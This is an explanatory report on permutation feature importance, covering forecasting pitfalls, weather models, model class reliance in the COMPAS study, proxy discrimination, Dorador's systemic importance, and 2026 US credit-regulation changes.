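Shuffling the rows before an index shift removes the yearly pairing, but it makes the procedure depend on a random draw instead of a fixed rule. Shuffling also doesn't address autocorrelation. If the analyst permutes the lags separately, the two-lag forecaster still gets scores of 8 and 2, because the false jumps arise within each altered row.

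The scores are also less precise than they would be with the same number of independent rows. Suppose the input of a linear model is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.95 between successive days that fades geometrically over longer gaps. Then 730 days of data give an estimate of the input's variance, and therefore of the squared prediction-change score, that is about as precise as one from 37 independent days. The score's relative standard deviation is about 23%, whereas a formula for independent rows would give 5%. Resampling blocks of days instead of single days gives a more realistic estimate of this uncertainty.

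### Importance at different horizons

A forecaster can rely on different inputs to predict tomorrow than to predict next month. Suppose the correlation of a series with its latest value, x(t), is multiplied by 0.95 each day. The best forecast h days ahead then multiplies x(t) by 0.95ʰ. Suppose the forecaster also adds half of a calendar input with variance 1 and known future values. The table shows the expected squared prediction changes.

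| Days ahead | Latest value | Calendar input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The latest value ranks first for forecasts up to 13 days ahead, and the calendar ranks first after that. Averaging the scores over all horizons would hide this reversal, so the analyst should report each horizon separately.

Some forecasters predict one day ahead and then use that prediction as an input for the next day. To measure importance for the day-ten forecast, the analyst permutes only the original inputs and runs all ten steps again. Permutation can create impossible histories, and the resulting errors can grow over the ten steps. For example, the forecaster f = 2x(t) − x(t − 1), applied ten times, predicts 11x(t) − 10x(t − 1) for day ten. Its two lags score 242 and 200 when permuted separately but 24 when permuted together.

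The test rows should contain only the data available when the forecast would have been made. A utility that forecasts demand ten days ahead has only a weather forecast for that day, and a good ten-day weather forecast stays closer to the seasonal average than the actual weather does. If the analyst uses the measured temperature, temperature's score will be too high. Buckmann and Joseph describe the same issue in economics, where agencies publish figures late and then revise them. If a figure comes out a month late, a forecast 12 months ahead is for 13 months after the latest data.

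### Scoring a sequence of models

Many forecasters refit their models as data arrive, so a ten-year record of forecasts may come from ten or more prediction functions. The analyst then has to run each altered row through the model that was in use on the row's date.

The shuffled values should still come from the whole test period, even if each model serves for only 12 months, because slow-moving inputs change little in a year. For a monthly series with a correlation of 0.95 between successive months, the average squared difference between two months of the same year is 0.38, compared with 2 for months that are far apart. Shuffling within each year would therefore give the input only about a fifth of the score it would get from shuffling across the whole period.

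An average over the sequence of models can hide a change in them. If an input has a coefficient of 0 in the first half of the models and 2 in the second half, the average squared prediction change is 4, the same as for a constant coefficient of 1.41. Only the latest model will make the next forecast, so its score is more relevant than the average to anyone relying on that forecast.

Buckmann and Joseph forecast the change in US unemployment one year ahead, using past changes in unemployment and nine other economic variables. They made 359 monthly forecasts for January 1990 to November 2019, and refitted most models every 12 months on all the data available by then. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was the most accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.559 percentage points. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients,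 had an error of 0.639.

Past unemployment had no predictive power in the ridge regressions fitted on data up to 2000 and up to 2008. In the regression fitted after the financial crisis, rising unemployment predicted further rises. Buckmann and Joseph attribute this to the long period of high unemployment growth that followed the crisis. The gradient boosting models learned a more stable relationship, in which very large changes made further increases less likely. A single score for past unemployment over all 30 years would not show this difference.

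They also compared permutation scores based on errors with scores based on changes in predictions, and the two disagreed. For the random forest, the interest rate on three-month treasury bills looked more important when they measured the rise in error than when they used Shapley values, which explain the predictions. The scores based on changes in predictions agreed more closely with the Shapley values.

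Changing relationships can explain such a disagreement. Suppose a linear model has learned a slope of 1 for an input with a variance of 1, but the true slope falls to 0.5 in the test period. The expected squared prediction change is still 2, while the expected rise in squared error falls to 1. Buckmann and Joseph checked this explanation by training models on months sampled from the whole period and testing them on the rest. The relationships then hardly differed between training and test data, and the error-based scores agreed strongly with the Shapley values. These models are useful for this comparison, but they use future data to predict the past, so they can't show how well anyone could have forecast at the time.

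Researchers disagree about whether to compute importance on training or test data. Dorador argues that training data are enough to measure what a model relies on, because overfitting doesn't alter that reliance. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, objects that an input can look important in the training data because the model has exploited chance patterns. It therefore averages Shapley values over successive out-of-sample forecasts, each from a model fitted only on earlier data. *Maximally Machine-Learnable Portfolios* (2023) similarly collects Shapley values for the three months after each training period ends, refitting its models every quarter.

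These out-of-sample averages describe the models and rows that produced the actual forecasts. But they only partly address the objection about chance patterns, because an overfitted model keeps using useless inputs in new rows, and detecting this mistake requires the outcomes.

*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide the out-of-sample loss among the inputs. The method works with any model and any loss function. The inputs' contributions add up exactly to the loss, which permutation scores generally don't. A second measure gives each input's importance for the in-sample predictions of the entire sequence of models, and a third compares the two rankings. If an input ranks high for the predictions but does little to reduce the loss, the models relied on something that didn't help. The paper applies these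 measures to forecasts of US inflation. Four of the researchers later extended the approach to investment in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much each input, or group of inputs, contributes to the performance of a portfolio built from the forecasts.

### Tornadoes and winter storms

Meteorologists adopted permutation importance early. In *Making the Black Box More Transparent*, McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019) used it on several weather models, including a neural network that predicts whether a storm will produce a tornado within the next hour. The network receives 12 radar maps of the storm and five vertical profiles of the nearby atmosphere. The researchers shuffled whole maps between examples, which is the spatial equivalent of keeping lags together. This shuffling still mixes dates.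 In their illustration, a temperature map from January 1970 may be paired with a humidity map from April 2012.

They compared single-pass and multipass permutation. The single-pass version permutes one input at a time and restores it before moving on. The multipass version finds the input whose permutation reduces accuracy most, leaves it permuted, and repeats the search among the remaining inputs. It is meant for redundant inputs, since one of a pair may look unimportant as long as the other is intact.

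Both the single-pass and multipass versions ranked the north–south wind first for tornadoes. Relative humidity came second in the single-pass ranking but seventh in the multipass one. After the multipass procedure permuted nine inputs, the network did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. In the single-pass version, all but the top few inputs had nearly the same score, because it permuted one input at a time and left the other 16 intact.

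The multipass version doesn't replace group permutation for lags. It shuffles each input separately, so after two passes the two-lag forecaster would have a squared prediction change of 6.2 instead of 2.4.

McGovern and colleagues trained models to distinguish rain, freezing rain, snow and ice pellets. A random forest and a support vector machine performed about equally well but relied on mostly different inputs. The top-ranked input was the temperature surface air would reach if water evaporated into it for the forest, and winds higher in the atmosphere for the support vector machine. The researchers had already removed inputs with correlations above 0.7, so near-duplicates can't easily explain the difference.

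Rows can also fail to be exchangeable when they aren't in date order, as in the winter data. Each precipitation observation appeared in three rows, one each for weather-model data from 6, 12 and 18 hours earlier. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that these rows are not independent, but they had only one winter of observations and wanted more data. An ordinary shuffle treats the three rows as separate cases and mixes their lead times. Permuting within each lead time would avoid the mixing and give a separate ranking for each one.

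## What can an outsider learn about a proprietary model?

An outsider who can send rows to a proprietary model can compute the same permutation scores as its owner. Someone who has only a record of past predictions can at best estimate a range of scores, and that range depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the record. With either kind of access, a score of zero for race or sex doesn't prove that the model treats groups alike, because other inputs can carry the same information. Dorador's second measure, systemic importance, is meant to capture this indirect influence, but its published formula depends on the units of the inputs, and it is simpler to compare the average predictions for each group.

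### Queries and records

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from a vendor that keeps its model secret. An auditor with a test account and a table of applicants can compute permutation importance directly. However, a model can mislead an audit by behaving differently on artificial inputs.

Some outsiders can't run the proprietary model on inputs they choose. A defense lawyer, for example, may have only a table of past defendants, with a few facts about each and the risk scores they received. The lawyer can fit a new model that predicts those scores and permute its inputs to measure their importance, but many models may fit the table equally well while relying on different variables.

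| What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Queries and input rows | Prediction-change scores |
| Queries, input rows and true outcomes | Loss-increase scores as well |
| Past predictions and some of the inputs | A range of scores, under an assumption |
| Past decisions for only some of the cases | A wider range |

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues designed model class reliance for this problem. The analyst first picks a class of models, fits a reference model f_ref and chooses a tolerance ε. Every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of f_ref counts as a good model. Fisher and colleagues call this collection a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range

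[ lowest MR(f), highest MR(f) ] over all good models f

where MR is model reliance, the error after scrambling an input divided by the error before.

The two thermometers show how wide this range can be. Suppose forecaster A's owner publishes only past forecasts, and an outsider tries to reproduce them with linear models that use both readings, which have a correlation of 0.995. The airport reading's true loss-increase score is 20,000. If the outsider accepts any model with a typical error of up to 5 megawatts, the coefficient on the airport reading can be anything from about 10 to 30, and its score anything from about 5,000 to 45,000. With a tolerance of 10 megawatts, the score can be anything from zero to about 80,000, so the outsider can't tell from these forecasts whether A uses the airport reading at all.

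Finding the ends of the range requires searching the whole class. Fisher and colleagues gave a procedure for linear models and for kernel regressions, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. They had none for neural networks.

### The COMPAS study

COMPAS, a proprietary tool from Northpointe (now part of Equivant), scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much it relies on race and sex. They had no access to the model, but a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, contained past defendants' scores. They kept the 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian, because the other categories had too few people.

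The outcome in their analysis was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, so a good model was one that reproduced the score, whether or not the score was accurate. They divided five inputs into an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony) and an "inadmissible" group (race and sex). They fitted a kernel regression to 500 defendants and measured reliance on the other 2,873. They set the tolerance at 10% of the model's cross-validated error.

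| Inputs permuted together | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Permuting race and sex thus raised the error of a good model by at most 56%, and some good models didn't use either. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score, and a smaller role than the three admissible inputs. The ranges of importance for the two groups of inputs don't overlap, although their 95% intervals overlap slightly. Retraining gave similar results, with error falling by 6% without race and sex and rising by 87% without the admissible inputs.

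The conclusion about COMPAS assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that the dataset lacks. Nobody can check this without access to COMPAS. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption on simulated data, using a class of straight-line models and a known true function that they made increasingly curved. The intervals covered the true reliance at the intended rate up to a moderate amount of curvature. Beyond that, they covered it less often than intended, mostly because the assumption no longer held. More data generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer.

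Because model reliance is a ratio, the result also depends on which inputs the dataset includes. If the dataset included more of the inputs that COMPAS uses, the original error would be smaller, and the same use of race and sex would produce a higher ratio.

Finally, the admissible group includes some of the influence of race. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can be a reasonable predictor of risk and also a proxy for race, because arrest rates for misdemeanors and drug offenses differ between racial groups. If COMPAS gives Black defendants higher scores because of such convictions, the range for race and sex doesn't include that effect.

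### Decision-makers who can't answer queries

Vebman also proposes using models fitted to past decisions, like those of the Supreme Court Justices, to study admissions officers and other human decision-makers. Such a model estimates the average decision for each combination of inputs, so the permutation must create only combinations that could occur in real cases.

Vebman proves a connection between reliance and fairness. Let b be the squared error of the true average-decision function, and let r be its squared error after a sensitive variable is permuted. Then r is never below b, and the two are equal only if the average decision doesn't depend on the sensitive variable once the other variables are known. For yes-or-no decisions, this equality is the fairness criterion called conditional statistical parity, so testing whether r equals b tests for parity. Fisher and colleagues caution that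 the criterion becomes superficial if the other variables include proxies for the sensitive one.

When records are missing, Vebman computes bounds. In a simulated example, 10,000 students apply to a school and 8,313 answer a survey about whether they got in. If the school admitted 13% of the respondents with a certain race, sex and test score, the admission rate for all such applicants lies between 11%, if it rejected every nonrespondent, and 28%, if it admitted them all. The bounds showed that the admissions officer relied more on race and on sex than on test scores, but not which of the two mattered more. The calculation applies the overall response rate to every type of applicant, although the response rate in the simulation depended on race and sex. An auditor would need a separate response rate for each type.

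In the study of interruptions at the US Supreme Court, 11 of 21 Justices relied most on the advocate's gender, seven on whether they would later vote for the advocate's side, and three on the advocate's experience. For many Justices, the scores for gender and vote were very close. Some estimated scores were negative. The theorem rules this out for the true function, so the fitted models must have contained errors.

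### Why a score of zero doesn't rule out proxies

Suppose the vendor's credit model subtracts 50 points from applicants who live in a certain district. In one group of applicants, 80% live in that district, compared with 20% in a second group. The model has no input for group membership, so permuting that variable doesn't change the predictions, and its importance is zero. Yet the deduction lowers the first group's average credit score by 30 points more than the second's.

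The district's score doesn't reveal the gap either. Its expected squared prediction change would still be 1,250 if both groups were equally likely to live there. Conditional permutation can't help, because it also gives an unused input a score of zero. To find the gap, the auditor has to know each applicant's group and compare the groups' average predictions.

A positive importance score for a protected attribute can also be misleading. If the vendor added 30 points for members of the first group, the gap would close, but group membership would then have an importance score of 450.

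### Systemic importance

Dorador proposes systemic importance for stress tests, in which a disturbance to one input comes with disturbances to related ones, and for finding hidden reliance on protected attributes. The procedure permutes input j and then adjusts every other input k in the same row:

new xₖ = old xₖ + cor(xₖ, xⱼ) × (new xⱼ − old xⱼ)

The model then makes predictions for the adjusted rows, and the average change in its predictions is the raw score. Dorador divides the raw scores by their sum, as in the direct version. An input's indirect share is its systemic share minus its direct share.

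The adjustment applies only to correlations above a threshold. The software sets this threshold by simulating unrelated inputs and taking a high quantile of the correlations that arise by chance. The default is the 90% quantile, but Dorador used 99% for the case studies. With 2,380 rows, that threshold would be about 0.05, so the adjustment would apply even to very weak correlations.

The case studies use the two datasets from the comparison of permutations. In the mortgage data, the protected attribute is whether the applicant is Black. In the German credit data, it is a variable that combines sex and marital status.

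| Model and form of the score | Direct | Indirect | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, race included, squared | 0.03% | 1.43% | 1.46% |
| Mortgage, race included, absolute | 0.92% | 3.88% | 4.80% |
| Mortgage, race excluded, squared | 0% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| Mortgage, race excluded, absolute | 0% | 4.19% | 4.19% |
| Credit, sex and marital status included, squared | 3.10% | −1.73% | 1.37% |
| Credit, sex and marital status included, absolute | 5.05% | −1.88% | 3.17% |
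| Credit, sex and marital status excluded, squared | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Credit, sex and marital status excluded, absolute | 0% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

For the mortgage model that includes race, the systemic share is more than 40 times the direct share when measured with squared changes, but only about five times when measured with absolute changes. Dorador concludes that the model without race still relies on race indirectly, through inputs such as the loan's size relative to the property's value, the applicant's credit score and whether the applicant had a mortgage denied.

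These models predict an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and don't decide who gets a loan. Denial is one of their inputs, so part of the link to race may come from lenders' past decisions. The two mortgage models also differ in more than the use of race. The first is an ordinary regression and the second is a sparse one, so excluding race may not be why the share fell from 1.46% to 1.11%.

Dorador interprets the negative indirect share in the credit data as a sign that sex and marital status have weaker links than average to the other inputs. It doesn't mean that those links reduced the effect. For example, if two inputs have raw direct scores of 1 and 9 and raw systemic scores of 1 and 19, the first input's share falls from 10% to 5% even though its own score hasn't changed.

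The near-zero result for the model without the protected attribute is reassuring about that model. But Dorador's sparse credit models used only about two of the 20 inputs on average, and a model with more inputs would have more possible proxies. The result also depends on how the analyst coded the combinations of sex and marital status as numbers. If the numbers are arbitrary, renumbering the categories changes the correlations and therefore the score.

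### What "reliance" means for an unused attribute

An attribute that the model never sees can have a positive systemic score just because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Forecaster C uses only the downtown reading, yet the systemic score of the airport reading is still about 19,800 before normalization, almost the same as forecaster A's 20,000. If the weather gets hotter, both readings rise and C's forecasts change, so the score describes that situation well. But if the airport thermometer breaks, C's forecasts don't change. Dorador lists sensor failure among the reasons for stress-testing a model, but for a single broken sensor the direct score is the right measure, not the systemic one.

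Similarly, race's systemic share of 1.11% in the mortgage model shows that the model uses inputs that correlate with race, as almost any model of people's finances would. It doesn't show that the model uses those inputs because of their link to race, or that they would predict poorly apart from that link. Dorador notes that systemic importance reflects the model's behavior, not causal structure, but still describes the result as reliance on a protected attribute.

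The share is also hard to interpret as an amount. In the credit example with the two groups, the raw systemic scores are 1,250 for the district and 450 for group membership, so membership's share is 26%. Adding another unused column with the same correlation to the district would lower that share to 21% without changing the model or its predictions.

### Units and impossible values

The published rule adds a change measured in one input's units to another input. Suppose race has a correlation of 0.2 with the loan-to-value ratio, and the permutation changes the race variable from 0 to 1. The rule then adds 0.2 to the ratio, which changes 0.8 to 1.0 if the table records it as a fraction, but 80 to 80.2 if the table records it as a percentage. A regression fitted to percentages makes the same predictions for real applicants as one fitted to fractions, but this adjustment moves its forecast by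 only a hundredth as much.

Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of xₖ and dividing by that of xⱼ would fix this, as would standardizing all the inputs first. The published definition includes neither step. The software may standardize the inputs internally, but nobody can check this by reading the compiled package on PyPI. A user could test it by changing the units of one column, adjusting the model to match, and checking whether the scores change. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the percentages in the case studies depend on the units of the data.

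With the correction, switching a two-valued attribute in a linear model changes the forecast by the difference between the two groups' average forecasts, if no threshold applies. This is because the switch also moves every other input by the difference between the groups' averages for that input. In the credit example, the forecast changes by 30 points, which the auditor could have found by averaging the original predictions within each group. That comparison works for any model and needs no altered rows or further queries.

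Even with the correction, the rule can create impossible values. In the mortgage data, a denial is either 0 or 1, but the adjustment can turn it into 0.2 or 1.2. A linear regression's prediction changes in proportion to the adjustment. A decision tree typically separates 0 from 1 at 0.5, so moving a 0 to 0.2 has no effect on its prediction. Race could therefore have a systemic score of zero in a forest that relies heavily on a yes-or-no proxy, but a positive score in a regression that makes the same predictions for real applicants.

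### US credit and model-risk rules

Dorador describes fairness evaluation as mandatory in financial regulation, but US agencies relaxed their rules in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 letter and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it emphasizes independent challenge, oversight of outside vendors and documentation. Importance scores could support all three, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a method. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the issuing agencies as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also changed its rule on credit discrimination, effective July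 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the new version removes the "effects test," under which a neutral practice could be illegal because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A correlation between an input and race is therefore no longer enough to establish discrimination under that rule. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that adopting a neutral criterion as a proxy still counts as intentional discrimination, and that the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unaffected. A gap in average predictions can still matter for mortgages, but neither the gap nor a systemic score can show why a lender chose an input.
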